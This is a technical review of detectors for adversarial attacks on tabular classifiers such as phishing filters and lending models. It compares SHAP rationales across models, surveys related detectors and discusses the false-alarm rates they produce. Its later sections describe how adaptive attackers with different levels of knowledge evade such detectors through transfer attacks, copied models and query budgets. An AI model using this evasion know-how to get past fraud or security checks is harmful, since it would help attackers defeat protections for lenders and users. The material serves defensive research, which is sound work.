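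Random forests seem more stable than XGBoost by this measure, but the evidence is mixed. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the main experiment with five random seeds, the forest had the higher index all five times on UNSW-NB15, but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost had the higher index, even though its attributions moved about ten times as far in raw numbers. That raw comparison isn't reliable either, because XGBoost's attributions are in log-odds and the forest's are in probabilities.

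The results for ZOO matter more for a detector, because they show that attributions can move even when an attack fails. Under ZOO, XGBoost's accuracy on the phishing data averaged 0.980 across the attack sizes, compared with 0.981 without an attack, yet its attributions still drifted. Square Attack brought the average down to 0.362, so the model was far from robust, and ZOO failed because it could not find the right changes. If ineffective changes can shift attributions, small differences between unmanipulated rows may do so too.

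However, an attack can make each model's rationale drift far from its original while making the two models' rationales more alike. In the earlier three-feature phishing example, changing the dots and digits of the first address moved both rationales a long way in a similar direction, and the cosine similarity between them rose from 0.84 to 1.00. Measuring drift also requires the original row, which a defender never sees.

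The attacks in this study also ignored which values the tables allow. If a yes-or-no feature is evenly split between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.5, so an attack could change a 1 to 0.85, a value no real web page has. A tree's threshold may also lie so close to 1 that an impossible value of 0.99 falls on the other side of it. This might explain why tiny attacks caused so much drift, and valid attacks could well cause less.

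None of these studies measured how much the rationales of different models differ on the same dataset with and without an attack, which is the comparison a defender most needs. Thackshanaramana compared rationales only in the absence of an attack, and Rajhans and Khawarey did not compare the rationales of the models they attacked with one another.

### When attacks are rare

How low the false-alarm rate has to be depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of all rows is manipulated, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

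$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With one manipulated row in 1,000 and a 95% detection rate, as before, a million rows produce 950 real alarms. The number of false ones depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million rows | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90% |

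If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 4,200 hours at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 160 hours at 0.1%. A lender might accept 160 hours. But even at 0.1%, a phishing filter that disables links automatically would disable about one harmless link for every malicious one it caught.

A comparison of rationales seems unlikely to catch 95% of attacks while flagging only 0.1% of honest rows. If honest and attacked rows both follow bell curves with the same spread, their averages would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 0.21, that is a difference of about 1.0 in rank correlation. A tree ensemble and a linear model average 0.415 on honest rows, so attacked rows would have to average about −0.59. For two tree ensembles, attacked rows would have to average about −0.33.

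Attacks would have to nearly reverse the rankings, and nothing in these studies suggests that they usually do. Other measures, such as cosine similarity, might separate the rows better. The defender can also compare verdicts as well as rationales, which will catch some of the attacks.

### Reducing ordinary disagreement

One remedy is to set separate thresholds for different kinds of unmanipulated rows. The defender can group rows by predicted class, as when checking only accepted rows, or by region of the data. Suppose that 90% of a lender's applicants are employees and 10% are self-employed. A single threshold might flag 0.2% of the employees and 8.2% of the self-employed, for an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. Separate thresholds could bring both groups to 1%.

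The self-employed would then have a lower threshold, so more of their manipulated applications would get through, and an attacker might claim to be self-employed for that reason. Each group also needs enough honest rows to set its threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 honest rows leave only ten below the threshold. Grouping rows by the model's confidence instead may not work well, because the results of Hwang and colleagues show that confident predictions can also have unstable rationales.

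Averaging attributions over five independent runs reduces random noise to about 45% of that in a single run, but takes five times as long to compute. A larger background also helps. On the large credit dataset, the transformer's top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with a background of 100 rows, and in 19% with 1,600 rows.

Hwang and colleagues also tested K-Means, which replaces the background with a small number of representative rows. It made repeated explanations much more consistent, but they often differed from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree, the difference in the top three features exceeded their reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly chosen rows. This matters if an applicant will read the explanation. It may be acceptable for a detector if every model uses the same representative rows, because detection depends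 more on consistent rationales than on faithful ones.

Defenders can also average the attributions of several neural networks trained with different seeds, which should reduce the variation from training. But averaging doesn't remove the disagreement between a linear model and a tree ensemble that has learned an interaction, because that disagreement isn't random.

The third remedy is to judge each pair of models by its usual level of disagreement. A rank correlation of 0.4 is normal for a tree ensemble and a linear model but 1.3 standard deviations below average for two tree ensembles. With this adjustment, a detector can combine several pairs fairly. With only one pair and one threshold, it flags the same rows with or without the adjustment, because subtracting the same average from every row's score doesn't change their order.

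A finer version learns the usual relationship for each feature. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' attributions for feature $i$, the defender can use honest rows to fit a line that predicts one from the other, and then measure the error

$$e_i = b_i - (c_i + m_i a_i),$$

where $c_i$ and $m_i$ are the intercept and slope of the line. If a neural network always gives age half as much weight as the trees do, $m_i$ will be about one half and the habitual difference will disappear. This can change which rows look suspicious, so it could improve detection even with a single pair.

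The correction works less well for interactions. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two models' attributions differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha x_1 x_2$, which changes from row to row and depends on both features. The defender could fit a more flexible model to predict these differences, but that model would need more honest rows and would be least accurate for unusual combinations of features. Honest applicants with unusual circumstances would still get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

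## Whether other detectors do as well

Comparing rationales across models requires several models and a feature attribution from each. Some simpler detectors run a second model but compare only the predictions, and others compute attributions for a single model. If one of these catches the same attacks, the defender saves much of the work and avoids the false alarms caused by ordinary disagreement between model families.

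Published results are hard to compare because each study uses its own data, attacks and measure of success. Detection figures are safe to compare only when one study has run several detectors on the same attacks. One common measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of honest rows it lets through. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest rows has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but nearly all of its alarms would be false when attacks are rare.

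### A second model without rationales

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) start from much the same premise as Fujitsu, that an alteration designed for one type of model affects other types differently. But they work with images and compute no rationales. Their main model is a convolutional neural network, and they train simpler surrogates, including logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine, to reproduce its answers.

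The simplest of their detectors raises an alarm when a surrogate and the network predict different classes. Another compares the probabilities that they give to every class. If $F_c(x)$ is the network's probability for class $c$ and $G_c(x)$ is the surrogate's, the distance is

$$d(x) = \sum_c |F_c(x) - G_c(x)|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 when both models are certain of different classes. A third detector looks only at the surrogate and raises an alarm when its confidence in its own prediction is low.

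Feldsar and colleagues attacked the network with seven methods in 23 settings and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. They ran an earlier detector, MagNet, on the same attacks. MagNet reconstructs each image with a network trained on clean images, then compares the main model's predictions for the original and the reconstruction, so it needs no second classifier. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each detector caught, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

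| Images | Classes | Probabilities | Surrogate's confidence | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.4 (2.5) | 92.0 (4.8) | 89.1 (4.9) | 100.0 (5.3) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 88.9 (6.5) | 97.9 (5.6) | 97.8 (5.5) | 91.7 (7.3) |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 75.5 (4.1) | 87.9 (5.9) | 82.3 (7.3) | 79.4 (7.3) |

MagNet did best on the digits. On the other two datasets, comparing probabilities caught more attacks than MagNet and raised fewer false alarms. So a second classifier can help, but a defender can get similar results without one.

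The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, comparing classes caught only 23% of the strongest PGD attacks, while comparing probabilities caught all of them. Against DeepFool, the shortest-step attack, comparing classes caught 83% and comparing probabilities caught 68%. Comparing classes may have done poorly against PGD because the surrogates took the main network's internal activations as input, and an attack that distorts those activations can mislead both models. Feldsar and colleagues used the activations because the surrogates could not classify the raw photographs accurately. A second model added to a tabular classifier should receive the original row.

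Comparing classes and checking confidence together worked well against both kinds of attack. The paper reports a 98.3% detection rate for this combination on CIFAR-10, but its summary scores, which weigh detection against false alarms, are consistent with a rate of about 93%.

On tables too, comparing probabilities is a serious alternative to comparing rationales. With two classes, the distance is twice the difference between the models' probabilities. The earlier phishing example has two linear models and three features, and we can treat the sums as log-odds. When the attacker moves the digits of the second phishing address to −1, both models call it harmless, but one gives an 11% probability of phishing and the other 43%. The distance is 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 catches the attack that a vote would miss. Across all seven rows of the example, this threshold flags the same rows as the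 cosine, including the false alarm, and misses the same two attacks.

Rationales can add information beyond the models' probabilities only when those probabilities are similar but the reasons for them differ. For example, one model might classify an address as harmless because it has few digits, and the other because it is short. It is unknown how often attacks produce such rows.

Comparing probabilities also works better than comparing classes for detecting attackers who work by trial and error. Many of their attempts fail to change the class the main model predicts, so the models usually still agree on the class. On Fashion-MNIST, comparing classes flagged 6% of failed attacks, while comparing probabilities flagged 98.5%.

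The detection rates are close to a best case, because Feldsar and colleagues used examples of all the attacks to choose the combination of surrogates. When they used examples of only one attack, the results on CIFAR-10 varied a lot. They also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the main network and the kind of surrogates in use, but has to train copies of the surrogates on similar images. According to their summary, they detected these attacks about as well as ordinary ones. The test does not cover an attacker who has the actual surrogates.

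### Judging a row by its neighbours

Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data*, also train a surrogate model, but they use it to find known rows that resemble the incoming one. They then check whether the main model's prediction is consistent with those rows.

Their surrogate consists of 2,500 approximation reducts. A reduct is a small set of features that is nearly enough to determine the model's decision. In the paper's example, three applicants with an income of 50,000 and a credit score of 700 all get a loan despite their different ages, so income and credit score form a reduct. A known row counts as a neighbour if it matches the incoming row on at least one reduct. The median neighbourhood contained about 3% of the dataset.

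The method then computes several "diagnostic attributes", such as the size of the neighbourhood and the surrogate's uncertainty. Another attribute, prediction consistency, is the share of neighbours whose true class matches the main model's verdict:

$$PC(x) = \frac{1}{|N(x)|} \sum_{z \in N(x)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[M(x) = d(z)\bigr].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the class the main model predicts, $N(x)$ is the set of neighbours, $d(z)$ is the true class of neighbour $z$, and the bracket is 1 when the two classes match and 0 otherwise.

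A simple rule from the experiments reports an attack if uncertainty is below 0.23 and prediction consistency is below 0.35. With two classes, the first condition means that the surrogate assigns its answer a probability above about 96%. For example, if a lender's model approves an applicant but only five of the applicant's 20 neighbours repaid their loans, prediction consistency is 0.25. The rule then reports an attack if uncertainty is also below 0.23. Wawrowski and colleagues say that honest errors rarely meet both conditions.

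The full detector is a random forest or XGBoost model that takes these attributes as input. To test it, the researchers trained four types of model on each of 22 datasets: logistic regression, a support vector machine, XGBoost and a neural network. They attacked the models with seven methods, including PGD, ZOO and HopSkipJump. The detector's balanced accuracy was 0.94 to 0.97, and it missed 2% to 10% of the attacks.

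These figures are for whole batches of data, since the detector uses attributes aggregated over a dataset and learns to tell an attacked dataset from a clean one. The attacks typically cut the main model's balanced accuracy by about 0.7. Damage on that scale is much easier to notice than one false loan application among thousands of honest ones.

The detector also uses information that most defenders would lack. Its most important input was the attacked model's balanced accuracy, which a lender cannot calculate until borrowers repay or default. Wawrowski and colleagues repeated the test without this input but kept target consistency, another important attribute that also depends on the incoming row's true class. A test limited to attributes like prediction consistency, which needs the true classes of past rows only, would better measure how well the method works in practice.

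The paper does not report a false-alarm rate, but one can work it out from the balanced accuracy and the share of attacks missed. With all inputs, the detectors wrongly flagged about 4% to 9% of the clean data. Without the attacked model's balanced accuracy as an input, the random forest wrongly flagged about 25% of the clean data from datasets it was not trained on.

To test the detectors on unknown attacks, Wawrowski and colleagues left one attack at a time out of the training data. They report that the detectors caught 96% or 97% of the attacked data but also that they missed 8% or 10%, which is inconsistent. This test apparently contained no clean data, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Some of the "unknown" attacks were very similar to known ones. BIM is essentially PGD without the random starting point, and a separate classifier that had to name the attack often confused the two. A detector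 trained without BIM was therefore still trained on very similar examples.

A multi-agent debate system from February 2026 also uses the disagreement and evidence of varied detectors on tables, but it looks for anomalies, not attacks. An anomaly detector should flag an honest applicant with a very unusual income, but for an attack detector that would be a false alarm. An anomaly detector would also miss an attack that keeps the row typical.

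### Rationales from a single model

SHAP values have been used to detect attacks since at least 2019, when Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai published *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, another paper from Ben-Gurion University. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in an image classifier's second-to-last layer instead of for the pixels, because those neurons respond to higher-level features. On CIFAR-10, 64 neurons and ten classes give 640 values per image, which form its "signature". A neural network then learns to distinguish the signatures of normal images from those of adversarial ones.

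The detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The researchers also left one combination of attack method and distance measure out of the training data at a time, and the AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. However, the same method could stay in with a different distance measure, so this is a fairly mild test of unknown attacks.

Fidel and colleagues needed thousands of adversarial images to train their detector. Their signatures also require a layer of neurons, which a tree ensemble does not have. For a table, the natural substitute is the SHAP values of the input features.

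Watson and Al Moubayed's *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* used SHAP values of the inputs on two sets of hospital records and on chest X-rays. The records are more like tables than the X-rays are, although some contain a sequence of visits. One model predicted whether patients in the MIMIC-III intensive-care data would die, and another predicted high blood pressure from the Henan-Renmin data, which has 62 features per patient.

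Watson and Al Moubayed trained one detector on the SHAP values of both unattacked and attacked inputs. Two others use autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders are trained only on the SHAP values of unattacked inputs, so they should reconstruct those of an attacked input badly. All these detectors are compared with kernel density, an older method that doesn't use rationales and instead checks whether the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer are unusual. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the X-ray columns give the range over two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

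| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin | X-rays, same attack as in training | X-rays, different attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, trained on attacks | 77 | 81 | 99–100 | 46–58 |
| SHAP, autoencoder | 65 | 53 | 79 | 77–79 |
| SHAP, variational autoencoder | 66 | 53 | 85–88 | 86–88 |
| Kernel density | 67 | 67 | 83–84 | 66–72 |

On hospital records, rationales beat the older method, kernel density, only when the detector had already seen the attack. The autoencoders, which should work against any attack, did worse than kernel density. If the test had equal numbers of honest and attacked records, 53% is barely better than guessing. Even the autoencoder versions use some attack examples, because a small classifier learns from both kinds of record how much reconstruction error is suspicious. Good results on images are a poor guide to results on records, since on X-rays the variational autoencoder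 worked well against a new attack, while the detector trained on attacks fell to around 50%.

Watson and Al Moubayed suggest that the attack on the records changes SHAP values less than the attacks on the X-rays do. This attack also failed often. The two models still classified 43% and 44% of the attacked records correctly, so the detectors may have had to look for many changes that did not cause a misclassification.

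Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, disturb the input themselves. They add random noise to it and measure how far the prediction and the attributions change, so their method does not rely on rationales alone. If $Z(x)$ is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes before converting them to probabilities, and $\eta$ is the noise, the change in the prediction is

$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x+\eta) - Z(x) \rVert.$$

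They compute the attributions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. They set the thresholds for both changes using unmanipulated inputs.

Whether a large change is suspicious depends on the data. Noise affected the adversarial images more on the simple digits of MNIST, but it affected the honest images more on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise to separate honest inputs from adversarial ones as clearly as possible, although they call the method unsupervised. A defender would seem to need some examples of attacks to choose the noise this way.

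PASA's AUC was on average 14% higher on CIFAR-10, 4% higher on CIFAR-100 and 35% higher on ImageNet than that of other detectors that learn only from honest inputs. The tests also included network traffic records, but these averages are for images. Applying PASA to a lender's tree ensemble would be difficult because Integrated Gradients needs a usable gradient, which tree ensembles lack. Adding noise also produces impossible values in columns that encode categories.

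Bhusal and colleagues contrast their method with detectors such as ExAD, which combine several explanation methods and need examples of attacks. Later work applies attributions to tabular data. Kapri and colleagues compare attributions between two models, while Itzhakev and colleagues check those of a single model.

### Checking a row against its predicted class

If an attack makes a model classify a phishing address as harmless, the address may still look ordinary among web addresses in general but odd among harmless ones. Itzhakev and colleagues use this difference in a method they call class-specific anomaly detection. They train a separate anomaly detector on the unmanipulated rows of each class, then check every new row with the detector for the class that the main model predicts.

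They check the feature values and the rationale separately. For the values they use an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a row as anomalous if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. For the rationale they record the lowest and highest SHAP value of each feature among the honest training rows of each class. If $\phi_f(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $f$ and $c$ is the predicted class, the rule is

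$$\text{alarm if } \ \phi_f(x) < \min_c \phi_f \ \text{ or } \ \phi_f(x) > \max_c \phi_f \ \text{ for at least one feature } f.$$

The main models were gradient boosting, XGBoost, LightGBM and a random forest. The data described Twitter users, classed as hateful or not (115 features), intensive-care patients (74 features) and video transmissions (23 features). Two attacks, HopSkipJump and the similar boundary attack, queried the target model repeatedly. Five others built the altered row against a neural network and then transferred it to the target. These five differed only in how they chose which features to change.

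On the Twitter and hospital data, the query attacks succeeded on about 98% to 100% of the rows. They also left obvious traces, changing about 103 of the 115 Twitter features, and HopSkipJump needed about 120,000 queries per row. The transfer attacks changed about seven features and needed a single query. They succeeded on 3% to 86% of the Twitter rows and 8% to 49% of the hospital rows. In the most successful case, both the neural network and the gradient boosting model misclassified 86% of the Twitter rows, so comparing their predictions would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

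The feature values were enough to reveal the clumsiest attacks. The isolation forest caught every successful boundary attack on the Twitter data and 95% to 97% on the hospital data, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. It caught almost none of the transfer attacks on the video data. Results for the SHAP check varied even more, as the lowest and highest detection rates over all targets and attacks show:

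| Data | Query attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 26–100% | 22–100% |
| Intensive-care patients | 0.1–29% | 0–22% |
| Video transmissions | 1.5–88% | 0–90% |

These rates count only rows that fooled the target model, and some are based on very few rows. For example, the SHAP check caught 100% of the rows that fooled the Twitter random forest in one transfer attack, but there were only about five.

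Rationales and feature values seem to reveal different attacks. In one transfer attack on the gradient boosting model for the video data, the SHAP check flagged 90% of rows, while the feature values showed almost no sign of the attack. This is the best evidence from tabular data that a rationale can reveal an attack that the feature values don't, and the check needs only one model. In the boundary attack on the Twitter XGBoost model, however, the isolation forest flagged nearly all rows and the SHAP check only 26%.

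The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the SHAP check, and the rate could be high on a small dataset. If a new honest row resembles the $n$ training rows of its class, its SHAP value for a given feature has a chance of $2/(n+1)$ of being the lowest or highest of all. With $d$ features, the false-alarm rate can therefore reach

$$\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

The Twitter training data contained only about 408 different hateful users, so the limit for that class is 56%. The true rate is probably lower, because many features are correlated and many attributions may be exactly zero. For the smaller class of the video data, with 23 features and about 7,500 training rows, the limit is only 0.6%. The high detection rates on the video data are therefore more convincing than those on the Twitter data.

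A separate range for each class usually caught more attacks than one range for all classes. The most striking case is HopSkipJump on the video random forest, where the class ranges caught 88% of attacks and the common range caught 0%. But the range for one class always lies inside the range for all classes, so it also flags more unmanipulated rows, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. For the same reason, the class ranges should never catch fewer attacks, yet the paper reports that they caught 38.9% of boundary attacks on the video XGBoost model while the common range caught 47.0%. Those two figures cannot come from the same rows and the same attributions.

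The SHAP check is still attractive for a defender with a tree ensemble because it compares attributions only with earlier ones from the same model, which avoids the disagreement between model families. But like a comparison across models, it misses a plausible lie such as the applicant's false income of $50,000, because the SHAP values stay well within the normal range for approved applicants.

### The missing experiment

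The detectors combine the possible ingredients in different ways:

| Method | Second model | Rationales | Other evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapri and colleagues (comparison method) | Yes | From two models | Predictions of both models | Tables |
| Feldsar and colleagues | Yes | None | Classes, probabilities, confidence | Images |
| Wawrowski and colleagues | Yes, to find neighbours | None | Verdicts and classes of similar rows | Tables, in batches |
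| Fidel and colleagues | No | From one model | None | Images |
| Watson and Al Moubayed | No | From one model | None | Health records, X-rays |
| Bhusal and colleagues | No | From one model, with and without noise | Change in prediction | Images, network traffic |
| Itzhakev and colleagues | No | From one model | Feature values, in a separate check | Tables |

None of these studies reports results for votes, single-model rationales and cross-model rationales on the same attacks. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run with a table, a tree ensemble and a neural network of similar accuracy, and valid altered rows designed to fool each model. Every row would go through four checks: whether the verdicts differ, how far apart the probabilities are, whether the main model's SHAP values fit its predicted class, and how similar the two models' SHAP values are. The verdict check has no threshold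 to adjust, so researchers would set the thresholds for the other three on the same unaltered rows to match its false-alarm rate.

The results should list which rows each check caught as well as how many. If two checks each catch 80% of attacks, they may both miss the same 20%, so that running both catches no more than running one. They may also miss different rows and together catch every attack.

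## Attackers who know about the comparison

Most of the attacks described so far targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector.

### What the attacker has to find

Suppose model A decides and model B serves only for comparison. Let $P(x)$ be the permitted alterations of a row $x$, meaning those that keep the immutable features, obey the rules of the table and cost no more than the attacker is willing to spend. The attacker needs a row from the set

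$$E(x) = \{\,x' \in P(x) :\ y_A(x') = t,\ \ y_B(x') = t,\ \ s(x') \ge \tau\,\},$$

where $t$ is the verdict the attacker wants, $s$ is the similarity of the two rationales and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the defender compares only rationales, the condition on $y_B$ disappears.

A third model only adds conditions, so as long as the existing thresholds stay the same, it can remove rows from $E(x)$ but cannot add any. A defender who lowers the thresholds to offset the extra false alarms may let some rows back in.

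Adding more models does not necessarily rule out every attack, because honest customers have to get through. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 99 of every 100 honest applicants whom model A approves pass all the comparisons. An attack succeeds if it makes a bad application look like one of those 99, as the false income of $50,000 does in the earlier loan example.

Limits on what the attacker can change may therefore matter more than the number of models. In the worked example, an attacker who makes moderate changes to only the digits of the first phishing address cannot both fool model 1 and avoid the alarm, but one who also changes the dots can. If a lender asks for proof of income, $P(x)$ no longer contains any row with a false income, whichever models the lender uses. Honest applicants have to do some extra paperwork, but the requirement causes no false alarms. Some features are also calculated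 or looked up after the application arrives, so the attacker may not know the complete row that the models receive.

### Three levels of knowledge

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three kinds of attacker by what each knows, and the distinction also applies to tabular data.

An attacker with zero knowledge doesn't know that the detector exists, so they tune the row against model A alone. The defence then works as long as the attack usually either fails on model B or produces an unusual pair of rationales. This is the easiest test, and a detector that fails it will fail the others.

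An attacker with limited knowledge knows that the defender compares models and knows how the defender trained them, but has neither the models nor the exact training data. This attacker can train copies, look for a row that passes on them, and hope that it also passes on the defender's models. Comparing rationales may make this harder, because separately trained neural networks often give different rationales for the same row, so a row that barely passes on the copies could fail on the defender's models. Feldsar and colleagues used this kind of attacker in their adaptive test, though with images and without rationales.

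An attacker with perfect knowledge has every model, the background rows and the threshold, so they can check rows privately and submit only those that won't raise an alarm. This attacker is the most informative test for a defender to run, because if this attacker fails, the other two will fail as well.

### What secrecy buys

Fujitsu announced the comparison in 2023, so attackers can know that it exists. The defender can still hide the choice of models, the background rows and the threshold. How long these stay hidden depends partly on how much each answer reveals. Fujitsu's chat application marks suspicious links, so anybody with an account can see whether the filter flagged a link. A lender who replies only "rejected" does not reveal whether the main model or the comparison stopped the loan application.

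An attacker's chances also depend on how many attempts the defender allows. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers need fewer than 1,000 queries. One person submitting a loan application each month would take 83 years to make 1,000 queries, but a group of 100 would take only ten months. With a link checker that answers once a second, it would take 17 minutes. These times are only a rough guide, because an attack that also has to satisfy the comparison may need more queries.

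Query limits do little against an attacker who uses copies of the models to build the manipulated row. The transfer attacks that Itzhakev and colleagues tested needed only one query. Withholding the models may not help much either. Carlini and Wagner found one detector harder to evade than any other they tested. It classifies an image several times with random parts of the network switched off, and rejects the image if the answers vary. Yet 90% of the altered handwritten digits that they built on a separately trained copy evaded it.

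Randomness did make attacks harder, though. On colour photographs, attackers had to make changes about five times as large to evade the same detector, although people still couldn't see them. A defender of tabular data could try something similar by keeping a pool of comparison models and picking one at random for each row. An attacker would then have to get past most of the models or accept a high risk of being caught. Nobody seems to have tested this for rationales, and if the models often disagreed about unmanipulated rows, the thresholds for flagging a row would have to be loose.

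### Several explanations of one model

The best evidence on whether diverse rationales stop adaptive attackers comes from ExAD, a detector for images that is based on an argument from software security. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed running two or more variants of the same server program side by side on the same input, with a monitor that stops them all if they diverge.

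In one of their designs, the first variant uses only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the second uses only addresses that begin with 1. Any particular address an attack refers to is therefore invalid in one of the variants, and that variant crashes, which reveals the attack. Knowing the design doesn't help the attacker, so the defender doesn't need to keep it secret.

This guarantee holds only if all the variants behave equivalently on normal inputs and any input that compromises one variant triggers an alarm in another. Cox and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier systems that ran two different brands of web server and treated a difference above some threshold as a sign of attack. The security of those systems depends on the programs happening to differ enough on attacks and agree enough on all other inputs.

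Comparing a tree ensemble with a neural network is much more like comparing the two brands of web server. The first property fails because the models often give different rationales for unaltered rows, and the second fails because some altered rows fool both models. Diversity could still help for the reason given in the N-variant argument, but the guarantee does not apply here.

*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to five explanation methods for a single image classifier. Each method produces a map of how much each pixel mattered. A separate small network for each class and method learns what the maps of normal images in that class look like. ExAD flags an image if any of the five networks for its predicted class classifies its map as abnormal.

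They built one version of these networks from both normal and adversarial images and another from normal images only. On three image datasets, both versions caught 98% to 100% of the successful adversarial examples from six attacks that ignored the detector, with false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. Each attack had at most 100 test images per dataset, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

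Vardhan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the first version. The attacker altered each image further to make one chosen explanation method produce a normal-looking map. The table shows how many of these images ExAD still caught, averaged over the three datasets. Gradient-based methods use the slope of the model's score, while propagation-based methods trace the score back through the network layer by layer.

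| Explanation method targeted | Type | Caught by ExAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern attribution | Propagation | 88.6% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Propagation | 90.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | Propagation | 91.6% |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 98.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 99.7% |

In the worst case, the share of missed attacks rose from 2% or less to about 11%. This is a good result against an attacker who knows everything about the detector, but the attacker fooled only one method at a time.

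The five methods' failures were also correlated. When the attacker targeted layer-wise relevance propagation, the untargeted network that checks guided backpropagation caught only 18% of the images. When the attacker targeted a gradient-based method, all three propagation-based checks still caught more than 85%. The five methods together gave protection closer to that of two independent ones. A defender who compares five boosted tree ensembles might have the same problem.

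Vardhan and colleagues tried two ways of fooling all five methods at once, and both failed. They infer that fooling all five is considerably harder, which is plausible, but they also report memory errors and trouble finding settings that suited every method. A failed attack is weak evidence in this field. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the randomised detector left 60% of the images detected, but a better-designed one succeeded 98% of the time.

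### When the models vary instead

Using several models makes the attacker's task harder in some ways and easier in others. ExAD's five explanations all concern one classifier's verdict, so the attacker has to fool only that classifier. If the defender compares verdicts as well as rationales, the attacker has to fool two classifiers, and a row built to fool one often fails to fool the other.

ExAD checks each explanation against normal explanations for the predicted class. A comparison across models checks the rationales only against each other, so two very odd rationales will pass if they are odd in the same way. A defender could close this gap by adding the single-model SHAP check of Itzhakev and colleagues, but this would cause more false alarms.

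Tables may also give the attacker less freedom than images do. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixels to shape an explanation map, but a phisher may control only a few of the 63 features. SHAP values must add up to the model's score, so the attacker cannot choose a verdict and a rationale separately. In a linear model with independent features, the row determines the rationale. These points don't show that the defence works on tables, but they are reasons to test it there rather than assume it fails as it might on images.

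Earlier defences have a discouraging record. Carlini and Wagner found that an attacker who knew the detector could evade each of the ten image detectors they examined. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one, because adaptive attackers still succeeded with small changes.

*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about combinations. It builds many classifiers, each trained on images transformed in a different way, and argues that they can complement one another if they are numerous and diverse enough. But it finds that sets of two or three transformations are rarely effective against every kind of attacker. The computation needed for SHAP values and the false alarms limit a comparison of rationales to about two or three models, so it seems closer to these small sets.

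### What a near-perfect detector would imply

The difference in difficulty between detecting an altered row and classifying it correctly is smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands all changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to $\epsilon/2$, with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

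For a table, let the distance be the number of changed features. Suppose a detector classifies an unaltered row correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of it with up to four changed features. The new classifier must give the right class, without rejecting anything, when an attacker has changed up to two features. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming row. If the detector accepts the row, use the class it gives.
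2. If the detector rejects the row, search all rows that differ from it in at most two features for one that the detector accepts, and use that row's class.

The search always finds a row that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original row, which is at most two changes from the incoming row. Any row the search finds is also at most two changes from the incoming row, so it is at most four changes from the original. The detector never accepts a row that close to the original with the wrong class, so the class of the row found is always right.

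The proof requires a distance that is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of changed features meets both conditions, even if some features are immutable. The attacker's cost in money often doesn't meet the first, because replacing a new domain with a ten-year-old one costs more than the reverse.

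The resulting classifier may also be far too slow to use, since the search can be enormous. Tramèr therefore offers the theorem as a check on claims about detectors, not as a way to build classifiers. The search could be practical for small tables. With 20 yes-or-no features, only 211 rows, counting the original, differ from a given row in at most two features, so a defender could try them all.

To apply the check, Tramèr adds up a detector's errors:

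$$\text{robust accuracy} \ \ge\ 1 - (f + m + e),$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm rate, $m$ is the share of attacks missed and $e$ is the main model's ordinary error rate. Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate and protects a model with a 10% error rate. The sum is 12%, so the robust accuracy is at least 88%. If that held for every change to up to four features, there would be a classifier that is right at least 88% of the time after an attacker has changed any two. Mathov and colleagues fooled a credit network on almost every row by changing about two features, so such a classifier would be a remarkable advance.

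Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors for images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One claim implied 75% accuracy under attacks where the best classifier reached 30%. The claims were too strong mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and the results were taken to cover all attacks.

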